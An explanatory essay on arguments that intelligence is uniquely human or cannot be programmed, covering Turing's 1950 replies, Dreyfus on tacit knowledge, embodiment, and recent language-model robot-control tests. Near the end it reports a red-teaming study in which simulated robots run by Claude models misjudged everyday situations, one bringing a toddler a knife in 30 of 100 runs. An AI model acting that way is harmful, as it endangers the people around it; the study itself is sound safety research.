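# Claims that intelligence is human-only or cannot be programmed, and their place in debates on AI risk

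## What the claims say and where they come from

Some researchers think that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could do enormous damage, in the worst case by ending human life. Their worry centres on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine that matches human ability across most intellectual tasks, and on superintelligence, a machine far more able than humans across most of them. Critics give many different answers. Some think such machines are a long way off, and some expect engineers to correct mistakes as they go. Another answer, older than the field itself, is that some part of intelligence or agency belongs to humans alone, or that nobody can put it into a program. (Agency here means the capacity to pursue goals by choosing and adjusting actions. Whether it takes more than that is in dispute.)

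In its plain form the argument runs:

1. To be dangerous in the way people fear, a machine would need X.
2. X is human-only, or no one can program it.
3. So machines will not be dangerous in that way.

According to a critic's paraphrase, Michael Shermer, who founded the Skeptics Society, holds that wiping out humanity would take aggression, an emotion that a computer cannot feel. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) quote the paraphrase in *AI Risk Skepticism*, a survey of such arguments. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) call it hyperbole to say that mankind is building the tools of its own destruction, because they think artificial general intelligence (AGI) is impossible.

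People rarely spell out both premises. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used AI programs to extract 1,943 conclusions about AI, with the reasoning behind them, from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. Of these conclusions, 76% rested on at least one premise that the speaker never stated. Speakers nearly always stated their factual claims, but they left out about a third of their causal claims and 40% of their definitions. "Danger requires X" is a causal claim, or sometimes a definition phrased as one, so it is the kind of premise speakers often leave out. One podcast is a narrow sample, but the danger premise is still worth writing down, because it can be false even if machines do lack X.

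Six candidates for X come up often. One is tacit knowledge, meaning skills people have but cannot fully put into words, such as how to walk. Another is a body, sometimes along with a childhood and a culture. Critics also name originality, understanding as opposed to manipulating symbols, and the mathematician's insight into truths that no fixed set of rules can prove. The last is having goals of one's own rather than only those given by a maker.

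### A name for the pattern

Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy called this pattern "negative anthropocentricism" (their spelling). They built the term from two older ideas: the belief that humans are at the centre of things, and the habit, which psychologists have studied, of reasoning about unfamiliar species by analogy to people. "Negative" refers to the denial that machines can have human qualities. They write that critics "gatekeep" these qualities and see no way for "a cold, non-carbon-based entity" to have them. Elsewhere in the survey, they say such arguments assume that some features of intelligence, or some components an actor would need to be dangerous, are "human-only or un-programmable".

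The claim that intelligence is human-only is different from the claim that it cannot be programmed. A dog can catch a ball, for example, and nobody can write out that skill as rules. An argument that intelligence cannot be programmed may therefore have nothing to do with human uniqueness, and it would be unfair to treat it as human vanity.

The survey has a wider heading, the "'Something' Is Impossible Illusion", for claims that a particular achievement in AI is impossible. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy describe human-only claims as directly related to it, which suggests that human uniqueness is one of several grounds for calling something impossible. In practice the two headings overlap. The survey puts the claims that tacit knowledge and language are unique to humans under the impossibility heading, though they look like clear examples of negative anthropocentrism.

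Much of the material in the 2023 survey comes from an earlier paper of the same title, Yampolskiy's *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021). That paper sorted objections to AI risk into six groups: priorities, technical issues, AI safety, ethics, bias and miscellaneous. The thirteen technical objections include the claims that superintelligence is impossible, that AI can't be conscious, that it has no body and so can't hurt us, and that it can't generate novel plans. The paper had no heading for human-only claims, and it put a critic's list of nineteen things that only humans can have, from curiosity and imagination to wisdom and "even humor", under novel plans. The 2023 survey repeats many passages almost word for word, adds many more quotations, and regroups the material by what its abstract calls "the type of mistaken thinking involved".

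The main weakness of these two papers is that neither describes the debate neutrally. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy advocate AI safety work, and they assume from the first page that the sceptics are wrong and only explain how. The 2021 paper goes further and takes its vocabulary from discussions of climate-change denial.

The survey also sorts claims loosely. Under negative anthropocentricism it includes a doubt that AI developers would race ahead without regard for safety, and an argument that self-improvement would bring diminishing returns. Neither view requires believing that anything is human-only. The same heading includes the hope that AI will turn out like a well-bred dog. This is closer to the opposite error, anthropomorphism, which credits a machine with human traits without sufficient evidence, though here the traits are a dog's. The impossibility heading includes a remark that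 machines able to mimic the whole brain belong to Hollywood "at least for the near future", which doesn't rule them out later.

The term is a useful label for these claims, but it doesn't refute them. Some abilities might be human-only, so each such claim needs an answer on its merits.

### Turing's list of 1950

Most of the answers start with Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped found computer science. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden human and a hidden machine and has to work out which is which. Turing predicted that in about fifty years a machine would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of telling them apart after five minutes.

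According to *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025), Turing was responding to objections that critics, including the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, had raised between June and December 1949. His friend Robin Gandy, quoted in an introduction by Jack Copeland to Turing's paper, said that it was meant less as a penetrating contribution to philosophy than "as propaganda". Turing was an advocate too, though a franker one. He admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments, and said that if he had, he would not have taken such pains to point out the fallacies in opposing views.

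Turing answered nine objections. The theological objection was that thinking belongs to an immortal soul, which God gives only to humans. Turing thought this put an odd restriction on God's power. The objection he called "heads in the sand" was that thinking machines would be dreadful, so we should hope they are impossible. He offered consolation instead of a refutation, and suggested that people would like to show that humans are necessarily superior because "then there is no danger of him [Man] losing his commanding position." This is the only objection of the nine that involves safety. The others concern whether machines can think at all, and later writers supplied the premise that links thinking to danger.

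The mathematical objection starts from proofs by Kurt Gödel, Turing and others that any machine of a certain kind will answer some questions wrongly or not at all. Its proponents claim that humans have no such limit, but Turing replied that nobody had proved this. He added that a person who finds a question one machine can't answer correctly has beaten only that machine, and another machine may be cleverer.

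Jefferson had demanded that a machine write a sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt", and know that it had written it. Turing called this the argument from consciousness. He replied that we cannot check whether other people have felt thoughts either, short of being them, but we politely assume that they do. Teachers already use oral examinations to find out whether a pupil has understood something or learnt it "parrot fashion". If a machine could defend its choice of words in a sonnet under such questioning, Turing doubted that Jefferson would still call it an easy contrivance. He did not claim to have explained consciousness, but he thought the question about machines could be answered without an explanation.

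Other claims are that a machine will never do some particular thing, such as have initiative, tell right from wrong, fall in love or enjoy strawberries and cream. Turing gave sixteen examples, including having a sense of humour, which is also on the list from Yampolskiy's paper some seventy years later. He noticed that people usually offered no support for these statements, and guessed that they were generalising from the machines they had seen, which were ugly, served a single purpose and had very little memory. Under a separate heading, he discussed Ada Lovelace's 1842 remark that Charles Babbage's planned computer could originate nothing. One of his replies was that machines often took him by surprise.

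Two more objections concern differences between people and computers. The first is that nerves vary smoothly, while a digital machine jumps from one definite state to the next. Turing accepted this but said the difference would not show in the imitation game, since a digital machine can imitate a smooth one by picking answers with suitable probabilities. The second, the argument from informality of behaviour, is that no rulebook can tell a person what to do in every situation. For example, a driver who knows to stop at red and go at green may not know what to do if both lights come on together. Turing agreed that no such book was possible, but he separated "rules of conduct", which a person can know and follow, from "laws of behaviour", which hold of a person's body whether or not anyone knows them. The lack of a rulebook does not show that there are no such laws, and neither does a failure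 to find them. To illustrate the second point, Turing described a small program he had put on the Manchester computer that answered one sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to work out from its replies what it would do next.

The ninth objection Turing considered was based on telepathy, for which he thought the evidence was overwhelming, but that objection has not lasted. *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?* (2025) applies his list to a current dispute over whether AI can interpret research material. It replaces the telepathy objection with an "argument from hallucination" (hallucination is the tendency of AI systems to make things up).

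Three of the six candidates for X (originality, mathematical insight and understanding) have clear precursors in Turing's paper, and a fourth, tacit skill, has one in the argument from informality. Turing gives the body little attention. He thought a machine could learn without legs or eyes, and cited Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, as proof that education needs only some means of communication between teacher and pupil. Goals of one's own hardly appear, unless "initiative" counts.

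### How strong is the claim?

"Machines can't do X" can mean three things. It may mean that no machine could ever do X, even in principle. It may mean that X is impossible in practice, because no one could get the means to build a machine that does it. Or it may mean only that no system does X yet.

The mathematical objection is a claim of impossibility in principle. If it were correct, it would apply to every program anyone could ever write, on any hardware.

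Landgrebe and Smith call AGI "mathematically impossible", but their argument is for the strongest form of impossibility in practice. They are materialists, and they do not deny that a computer with the right equations and starting conditions could reproduce the workings of a brain. They claim that nobody can get those equations and conditions. A full physical description of a brain would have to fix the initial state of roughly 10<sup>26</sup> interacting particles, plus the surroundings with which the brain keeps exchanging energy and information.

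The weakest claim comes from the writer Ted Chiang, whom Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote as saying in 2017 that a robot able to come into someone's kitchen and make scrambled eggs was still "a long way" off. His remark was about the robots of 2017 and does not imply that there is anything robots can never do.

The difference matters because different evidence bears on each kind of claim. One working machine refutes the claim that machines cannot do something yet. A claim that something is impossible in practice fails if somebody achieves it without the ingredient said to be missing. A claim that it is impossible in principle is supposed to hold whatever engineers build, so the first thing to check is the proof. Writers also switch between these claims without saying so, usually from "no system does this" to "no system could".

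*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) addresses the same problem in the debate on machine consciousness, using a similar scale that separates practical obstacles from strict impossibility. It points out that when a researcher says present algorithms lack something crucial, the remark may be evidence that every digital approach will face the same limit, or it may suggest what to build next. Several well-known critics of current AI, such as Yann LeCun, are AI researchers with their own ideas about what is missing.

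### Writing rules and learning from data

"Cannot be programmed" is also ambiguous, and to see why one needs to know the two ways of getting a computer to do something.

The older way to program a computer to do a task is to write the rules. Turing described this in 1950 as asking a person how they do the task, then translating the answer into a table of instructions. This works for long division but fails when the person cannot explain how they do the task.

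Turing also estimated that programming an adult mind by hand would take about sixty people fifty years, even if they discarded none of their work. He suggested building a simple "child machine" and teaching it instead. Machine learning uses the same idea. People write a procedure that adjusts a program's internal numbers in response to data or feedback, but no one writes the resulting behaviour as explicit rules.

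In most current systems the numbers belong to a neural network, a large formula with a loose resemblance to nerve cells. A small one looks like this:

$$g(x) = C\,\sigma(Ax + b)$$

Here x is the input, say the brightness of each dot in a photograph. The network multiplies the inputs by the numbers in A, adds those in b, passes each result through a simple bending function σ, and mixes the results using the numbers in C to give an output, say a score for "cat". Modern networks stack many such layers and can have billions of adjustable numbers. To train one, engineers take n examples with known answers y and measure the average error,

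$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(g(x_i),\,y_i\big),$$

where ℓ is a penalty that grows as the output gets further from the right answer. A computer then works out which way to nudge each number to shrink the average, nudges them all slightly, and repeats this a vast number of times. Nobody at any stage has to say what a cat looks like.

In reinforcement learning, the system acts and receives a score instead of being given known answers, and training makes the choices that led to high scores more likely. Turing described the basic idea, using "reward" and "punishment" signals that he said do not presuppose feelings in the machine. He tried it on a machine of his own but did not consider the result a real success. The Go program AlphaGo Zero used self-play, in which a system produces its own training data by playing against itself.

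A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. During training, it gives a probability to each fragment that could come next in a passage, and the training procedure adjusts the network's parameters to raise the probability of the fragment that actually came next. Developers then usually train the model further to follow instructions and solve problems, partly by reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The scores may come from human ratings or from a verifier, a procedure that checks answers automatically, such as a software test suite or a proof checker.

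Turing foresaw that the teacher of a learning machine "will often be very largely ignorant" of what is going on inside it. The makers of a trained network can read every number in it and still be unable to explain how it performs a task. So a person who says that a skill cannot be programmed may mean that nobody can write out the instructions for it, which is often true. Or they may mean that training could not produce the skill either, but that claim needs a further argument.

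## The claim that human skill cannot be written as rules and needs a body

People can do many things that they cannot explain. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, called this tacit knowledge and summed it up as "we can know more than we can tell". Fjelland (2020), in *Why general artificial intelligence will not be realized*, retells two of his examples. Swimmers stay afloat because they never quite empty their lungs when they breathe out, and fill them more than usual when they breathe in. Very few swimmers know that they do this. Cyclists who start to fall to the left turn the handlebars to the left, and so keep their balance by riding in a series of small curves. Polanyi worked out that for a given angle of imbalance, the curvature depends on the speed v like this:

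$$\text{curvature} \propto \frac{1}{v^2}$$

A cyclist going twice as fast needs to turn only a quarter as sharply to correct the same imbalance. Cyclists conform to this rule without having heard of it, and learning it would not make them ride better.

The bicycle example supports the claim less than it seems to, because Polanyi himself wrote down a rule that describes how cyclists keep their balance. In Turing's terms, the cyclist has no rule of conduct for balancing, but there is a law of behaviour. Someone else, such as a physicist, can sometimes describe knowledge that is tacit for the person who has it.

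### Dreyfus's argument

Showing that nobody could put such a skill into a computer takes a further argument, which the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus supplied. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, hired Dreyfus as a consultant in 1964, and a year later he submitted a report that compared AI research to alchemy. According to Fjelland, the leaders of RAND's AI project called it nonsense and did not want to publish it. When RAND did release it, more people asked for it than for any other report in the institute's history. Dreyfus later expanded it into a book, *What Computers Can't Do* (1972).

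The AI programs of the time mostly manipulated symbols according to rules that a programmer had written. Applied to them, the argument runs:

1. Much of what a skilled person knows is tacit.
2. Nobody can state tacit knowledge as rules.
3. A computer can do only what somebody has stated as rules.
4. So a computer cannot have the skill.

Much skill is tacit, and Dreyfus argued from how people learn that nobody can state this tacit knowledge as rules. He and his brother Stuart described skill as a series of levels. Beginners follow explicit rules, like a learner driver who changes gear at the speed the instructor named. Experts respond directly to the situation. When experts try to explain what they are doing, they usually drop back to a lower level and give rules that a less skilled person would use. Engineers built "expert systems" by asking specialists such as doctors how they reached their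 decisions and coding the answers. The brothers concluded that such a program could never capture what the specialist knew.

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, thought that a program could represent human knowledge in symbols even if people don't store it that way. Dreyfus answered that AI researchers were treating this hypothesis as an axiom. His complaint was fair in 1972, when nobody had come close to writing down what an ordinary adult knows about kitchens.

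The argument has two weak points. One is the claim that a computer can do only what somebody has stated as rules, which is false of machines that learn. The other is the unstated assumption that a computer without the human skill has no other way to do the task. Chess is a counterexample, where IBM's Deep Blue, a program of the older, rule-based kind, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by evaluating enormous numbers of positions, without a grandmaster's feel for the board.

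### How Dreyfus's predictions turned out

In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) checked Dreyfus's 1965 report against what happened and called his predictions "astoundingly prescient". Armstrong worked at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, which took the dangers of AI very seriously, so he had no obvious reason to favour a sceptic.

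Dreyfus correctly predicted that the optimism of 1965 would fade. He described a cycle in which early success leads to lofty claims, then to unexpected difficulties and disappointment, and the field later repeated it. He expected programs to get stuck because human language is full of ambiguity that people resolve from context, and because people recognise objects by processes they are not aware of. Armstrong and colleagues give him particular credit because he was "right for the right reasons". *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (2018), a history of such disputes, adds that by 1965 Dreyfus already saw stagnation in machine translation, game playing, pattern recognition and problem solving.

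The people he was criticising had better credentials. Four men with long experience of computing and related theory wrote the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave artificial intelligence its name. They thought a carefully chosen group could in one summer make a significant advance on problems such as getting machines to use language, form concepts or improve themselves. Armstrong and colleagues think a reasonable reader in 1965 would have trusted the experts over an outsider with no background in AI, and would have been wrong to do so.

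Dreyfus pushed his conclusions too far. He wrote that "the boundary may be near", and that researchers could now do "nothing directly towards building machines which can be intelligent". He thought that in the long run they would have to consider non-digital machines. By 2014, when Armstrong and colleagues wrote, digital computers could beat everyone at chess, translate most passages well enough to follow, and win the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, whose clues are full of puns. Dreyfus later said that he had never called such achievements impossible. Armstrong and colleagues don't accept this, because his 1965 text strongly suggests that progress had a limit.

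Dreyfus had been more careful about chess. He had correctly said that no program yet played a decent game. His opponents arranged for him to play a program called Mac Hack, and he lost. When a computing bulletin made fun of him, he complained that he had never said a computer would not play chess.

Dreyfus missed machine learning even though an early form of it already existed. Frank Rosenblatt had built a learning machine, the perceptron, in the late 1950s, and *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* reads Dreyfus's criticism as covering it too. The perceptron was very limited, so his pessimism about it was understandable. But its basic procedure, which is simple enough to work through by hand, shows what is wrong with the claim that a computer needs somebody to state the rules.

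### A rule nobody wrote

Suppose someone wants a machine to steer a bicycle and can't say how it's done. They fit the bicycle with two sensors and record a good rider. One sensor measures the lean, in degrees to the left, with negative numbers for a lean to the right. The other measures the swing, meaning how fast the bicycle is tipping to the left, in degrees per second. At each moment the recording also shows which way the rider turned the handlebars. (The numbers here are invented, and a real bicycle is harder.)

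The machine computes a score from the two inputs:

$$s = w_1 \times \text{lean} + w_2 \times \text{swing}$$

If s is positive it turns left, and if s is negative it turns right. The weights w₁ and w₂ have to start somewhere, so let them start at 1 and 0. Whenever the machine disagrees with the rider, it changes each weight by this formula:

$$w_i \leftarrow w_i + 0.2 \times y \times x_i$$

Here x is the weight's input, and y is +1 if the rider turned left and −1 if the rider turned right.

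At the first recorded moment the lean is 2 and the swing is 1. The score is 2, the machine turns left, and so did the rider, so nothing changes. At the second moment the bicycle still leans slightly left (1) but is tipping quickly to the right (−3). The score is 1, so the machine turns left. The rider, who could feel what was coming, had turned right. The machine therefore adjusts:

$$w_1 = 1 + 0.2 \times (-1) \times 1 = 0.8$$

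$$w_2 = 0 + 0.2 \times (-1) \times (-3) = 0.6$$

This is the only mistake it makes in training. The table gives the scores for all four recorded moments with the old and new weights.

| Moment | Lean | Swing | Rider turned | Score with weights 1 and 0 | Score with weights 0.8 and 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | left | 2 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 1 | −3 | right | 1 (wrong) | −1.0 |
| 3 | −2 | −1 | right | −2 | −2.2 |
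| 4 | −1 | 3 | left | −1 (wrong) | 1.0 |

The correction at the second moment also fixed the machine's steering at the fourth, which it had not reached yet. The machine now steers by the rule "turn left if 0.8 times the lean plus 0.6 times the swing is more than zero". The rider never stated that rule and probably couldn't have. The programmer didn't write it either, but chose the inputs and wrote a procedure for changing the weights, which would work just as well for sorting apples.

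The machine does follow rules, since all it does is multiply and add, but these are laws of behaviour in Turing's sense. Dreyfus's argument depended on the claim that a person must first put the content of the skill into words, and nobody did that for this machine.

The example also shows a weakness of learning. If the correction factor had been 1 instead of 0.2, the same single mistake would have produced the weights 0 and 3. Those weights also get all four moments right, but they ignore the lean. In a new situation, with a lean of 4 and a swing of −5, one machine turns left and the other turns right. Four examples are not enough to determine which rule the rider was using. Larger systems have the same problem. Fjelland mentions a network that appeared to tell wolves from huskies but was detecting snow, because most of the wolf pictures had snow in them.

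The makers of modern neural networks don't have to write a skill down as rules, and Fjelland, who defends Dreyfus, accepts this. One of his examples is the board game Go, where experts often rely on intuition and can say only that a position has "good shape". DeepMind's program AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned from 150,000 games between competent players and then improved by playing against itself. Fjelland takes this as showing that computers can handle tacit knowledge.

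### A body, a childhood and a culture

Fjelland thinks a stronger argument from Dreyfus survives, that computers cannot acquire intelligence at all because they have no body, childhood or cultural practice. Dreyfus drew on the German philosopher Martin Heidegger, who held that people have the concept of a hammer or a chair only because they grow up in a culture where they handle such things. On this view, Go was a misleading test because it belongs to an idealised world, like that of theoretical physics, while people live in a messier one. Fjelland concludes that artificial general intelligence is impossible in principle, because "computers are not in the world".

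Fjelland's main argument is that computers cannot learn what causes what, which humanlike intelligence has to know. He argues that data alone show only that two things go together, and that to find out whether A causes B, somebody has to change A and see what happens to B. He says computers cannot do this because they have no bodies and do not act in the world.

Fjelland's own examples count against this argument. During the London cholera epidemic of around 1850, the physician John Snow suspected the water. Households supplied by a company with a polluted intake on the Thames had 315 deaths per 10,000, against 37 for customers of another company. Snow later had a pump closed, but these figures were already strong evidence, and he had not assigned anyone to a water company. The other example is smoking. As Fjelland says, researchers could not wait decades for an experiment, so they compared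 people who already had lung cancer with people who did not. Some causal knowledge therefore comes from carefully comparing data about other people's lives. Much more comes from reading about other people's experiments.

Computers can also intervene, by changing A and observing B. A program does this within a computer when it changes a line of code, runs it and looks at the result, and a robot can do the same with a cup. Fjelland's more careful wording allows for this. He writes that computers will never acquire humanlike intelligence "as long as" they do not grow up, belong to a culture and act in the world. He doesn't show that no machine could ever meet these conditions, which he would need to do to prove that humanlike intelligence is impossible for computers in principle.

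Fjelland's evidence from conversation is out of date. He asked Mitsuku, a chatbot that had won a yearly prize for humanlike conversation five times, whose hand he would be holding if he shook its hand. It answered correctly and called the question dumb, but when he asked why it was dumb, it changed the subject. Fjelland writes that any child could have explained. But Mitsuku worked largely from response patterns that its developer had written by hand, so it was the kind of program Dreyfus had originally criticised. Current language models can explain what is odd about the question.

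The best version of the argument is that growing up with a body, among other people, teaches a person what matters in a situation. Someone who walks into a kitchen notices the pan handle sticking out over the edge of the stove and the toddler beneath it, but not the number of tiles. Dreyfus thought that a program would have to pick out the relevant facts from an endless list, with nothing in the list to mark them as relevant. Turing's example of Helen Keller doesn't answer this argument, because Keller had hands, a family and a childhood, and she learned words by feeling her teacher spell them into her palm.

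In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, the computer scientist Mitchell (2021) draws a more modest conclusion from similar material. She describes four fallacies that lead AI researchers to expect too much too soon. One is the idea that intelligence is all in the brain, so that engineers could reproduce it without a body. She draws on research in embodied cognition, the view that people think partly with the systems they use to perceive and move. If so, a machine without a body may lack more than its engineers realise. Mitchell is criticising overconfident forecasts, and she gives housekeeping robots as an example of something that proved much harder than people expected. A reader can accept all of this and still think that machines will match human intelligence later or by some other route.

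### What language models learn about flowers

Researchers can test part of the claim on language models, because some of them learned almost everything from text. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared how people and models rate about 4,442 English words. The human ratings came from two existing collections. In one, 829 people rated words on features such as how pleasant, exciting or easy to picture they are. In the other, 3,500 people rated how much they experience what each word refers to through each of six senses (the sixth is sensation inside the body) and through actions of five body parts, such as the hands or the torso.

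The researchers put the same questions to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from OpenAI and to PaLM and Gemini from Google, four times each. They had to change the wording because a model would reply that it had no body when asked how far it experienced a word through the senses. The new wording asked how far "human beings" experience it.

GPT-4's ratings of words had a rank correlation with average human ratings of 0.93 for pleasantness, 0.76 for touch, and 0.66 for actions of the hand and arm. A rank correlation is 1 if two sets of ratings put the words in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The divide between ratings tied to the body and other ratings is not perfectly clean, since the correlation was only 0.64 for how exciting a word is, which has nothing directly to do with the senses.

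Averages can hide disagreement between people, so Xu and colleagues also checked whether each model agreed with individual people less than those people agreed with one another. In 16 of the 28 comparisons on features unrelated to the senses or movement (four models, seven features), they found no sign that the model did worse. The same was true in 4 of 24 comparisons for the senses and 2 of 20 for movement, and all these six involved GPT-4.

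Another analysis combined all the ratings in a group to measure how similar words are, as "pasta" is more similar to "noodles" than to "roses". Compared with the features unrelated to the body, the OpenAI models' match with people was only slightly worse for the senses, by 0.13 standard deviations, but worse by 1.87 for movement. The Google models' match was much worse for both, by 2.46 for the senses and 2.24 for movement.

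Training on images as well as text seemed to help GPT-4 and Gemini, compared with GPT-3.5 and PaLM, which were trained on text alone. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mostly in features that people associate with sight, and the strength of that association accounted for about 70% of the variation in the improvement. For Gemini's improvement over PaLM, the figure was 26%. Some of the benefit extended to touch, although none of the models had a sense of touch. But GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in many other ways that OpenAI has not disclosed, so the images may not explain all of the improvement.

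The results suggest that text is a poor source of knowledge about bodies, but they don't show whether the models' lack of this knowledge is permanent or has much to do with intelligence. Xu and colleagues offer a mundane explanation for the gap in movement, which is that people seldom write about what their torsos are doing. The wording of the question also seems to matter, since GPT-4 reached 0.88 on a separate set of human ratings about grasping. The main models date from 2023 and early 2024, although a check on the later DeepSeek-V3 gave results similar to GPT-4's. Rating how far "flower" involves the hands is very different from picking a flower, and a model could do well at either task and badly at the other.

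### Moravec's paradox and the robots of 2026

Robots are a better test of whether machines can acquire bodily skill, and for decades they gave Dreyfus's side its best evidence. High-level reasoning takes very little computation, while perceiving and moving take an enormous amount, a pattern known as Moravec's paradox after the roboticist Hans Moravec. Armstrong and colleagues quote the informal version, that everything easy for a person is hard for a computer, and vice versa. They think the Dartmouth group went wrong partly because nobody had noticed this yet. Computers were already doing calculations that only very able people could do, so parsing an English sentence didn't seem much harder.

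Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has made those skills so efficient that people don't notice any effort. Abstract reasoning is recent, and people are not especially good at it. This would also explain why so much bodily skill is tacit. Another, more practical explanation is that the internet contains a vast amount of text but very little information about how hard to grip a wet plate. These explanations account for why robots lag behind, but they don't give a reason to think that robots always will.

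Forecasts about personal robots have been bad. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) collects some of them. For example, a Wall Street analyst said in 1983 that the real market for personal robots was ten years away, and a South Korean minister said in 2005 that every household in the country would have a robot by 2020.

Robots' physical skills appeared to have improved by late 2026, though not uniformly. On November 10, Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 2.5, a model that turns camera images and instructions into movements. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) calls it the company's most capable model of this type, with better dexterity, reliability and safety. The company also wants robots to learn faster and work more safely in unstructured surroundings, according to InfoQ's *DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 Aims to Make Robots Safer, More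 Dexterous* (2026). The reported improvements are the developer's own claims, and the faster learning and safer work are aims rather than results. The model's predecessor, released in July, was still slow and clumsy at the most intricate tasks by DeepMind's own figures, as The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* reported.

A more surprising result is how well general language models can control robots, which they weren't built to do. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which models controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, a model got five practice attempts and then ten scored attempts in new rooms. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 scored attempts, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol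 in 41. Every model walked the robot to its goal every time, and most usually played a given melody on a toy piano. They did much worse at loading a dishwasher, with only five dishes ending up in the rack in 90 attempts across the models. No model finished an attempt with any laundry in the washing machine.

These results illustrate Moravec's paradox, since the tasks also included finding checkmate in one move and adding on an abacus. The test may exaggerate the paradox, though, because a model's weights did not change between practice and scoring, and it kept only the notes and code it had written. It could therefore carry forward only what it could put in writing, which is close to the handicap that Polanyi and Dreyfus described. A person who had to rely only on their own notes might also break some plates. Success in the simulation, on the other hand, does not guarantee success with real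 dishes.

*Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) bears more directly on the dispute about rules. It compares several ways of controlling a real two-armed robot. When GPT-6 Astra steered the robot directly from camera images, it succeeded 90% of the time on the harder of two object-selection tests, against 30% for a conventional control program. When it had to choose from a menu of ready-made movements with text descriptions, it succeeded only 25% of the time, even though the test was the easier one. The result fits Dreyfus's claim that skill cannot be written as rules, although a digital computer produced it. The experiment was published on the blog of Toloka, a company that sells data for training AI. It covers one robot in fixed set-ups, and each attempt cost about $5.

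In a case from another set of simulations, by contrast, people could put the missing know-how into words. 华尔街见闻's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, a report on a Chinese news site, describes a model that correctly identified a cooking pot but gripped it very awkwardly. When the testers added a short sentence about how to hold it, the robot lifted the pot steadily with both hands. In the same tests, general models did better than a specialised robot model at following instructions and understanding space, but all four did worse at handling objects.

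Other comparisons favour the general models more. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks robot-control systems across many benchmarks and puts language models first and second, ahead of every system with an architecture made for robots. On five benchmarks that Playground has followed since January 2025, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in a year, then to 43% in the next three months. Playground sells evaluations of such systems, so it has some interest in showing rapid progress, but it also says that the robots are still slow and that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

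The order in which these models learned matters more to the claim about bodies than their scores do. Children move before they talk, but these models took in an enormous quantity of text and images and then turned out to be able to steer a body. *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how an OpenAI employee gave GPT-6 Astra a cheap robot arm and some brushes and got a good painting of the Golden Gate Bridge on the fifth try. Outsiders can't inspect the training data, which may include more about robots than people assume. Even so, it is now hard to maintain that a machine must have a body before it can learn anything useful about moving one. Fine skill with the hands, or the sense of what matters in a room, may still require a kind of experience that no model has had.

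The experiments by Bhamidipaty and colleagues bear on that sense of what matters. They put five Claude models into six everyday situations, once as written scenarios and once in control of a simulated robot. The models were nearly always helpful, honest and harmless in the written scenarios, but when controlling the robot they often failed to understand their surroundings and behaved much worse. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the situations to bring out failures, so this figure does not estimate the rate in real homes. The results do support Dreyfus and Fjelland on one point, since the models could handle a situation on paper and then misjudge it when they had to act in it. But this weakness does not make machines safe. A machine can do harm over the internet without a body, and the robot with the knife was dangerous because it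 lacked the understanding that Dreyfus and Fjelland say machines cannot have.

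## AlphaGo Zero and the claim that a program cannot know more than its makers

Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, a computer Babbage had planned but not built, could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". She was warning readers against exaggerating its powers. If she meant that a computer only carries out instructions, she was right, and that is true of every program in this section. People often take her to mean something stronger, that a computer can do something well only if its makers already know how to do it well.

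A machine that follows instructions is less limited than this suggests. A programmer can write correct instructions for multiplying two enormous numbers without knowing the product. Turing thought the objection was appealing partly because people falsely assume that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it. Go is a counterexample. Players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. The rules take a few minutes to learn, and everything about how to play well follows from them, but people have spent thousands of years working it out.

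Modern critics have restated the objection. One, quoted by Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, writes that a computer cannot escape "its intrinsic determinism", and that surprises happen only when programmers can't "pre-compute all the possible results" of their programs. That exception covers nearly every interesting program, because running such a program is usually the only practical way to find out what it will do.

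A more plausible version of the claim is that if a machine learns everything it knows from human examples, it shouldn't be able to become better than the people in those examples, just as an apprentice who only copied a master wouldn't become better than the master.

In 2017 Carlos Perez, who writes about AI, declared that AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from DeepMind, had "clearly disproven" the claim that it is "impossible to gain intelligence that is beyond one's own experience". Perez was answering the AI researcher François Chollet. In a passage that Crivello quotes in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, Chollet argued that bottlenecks and diminishing returns keep self-improving systems from making exponential progress in practice.

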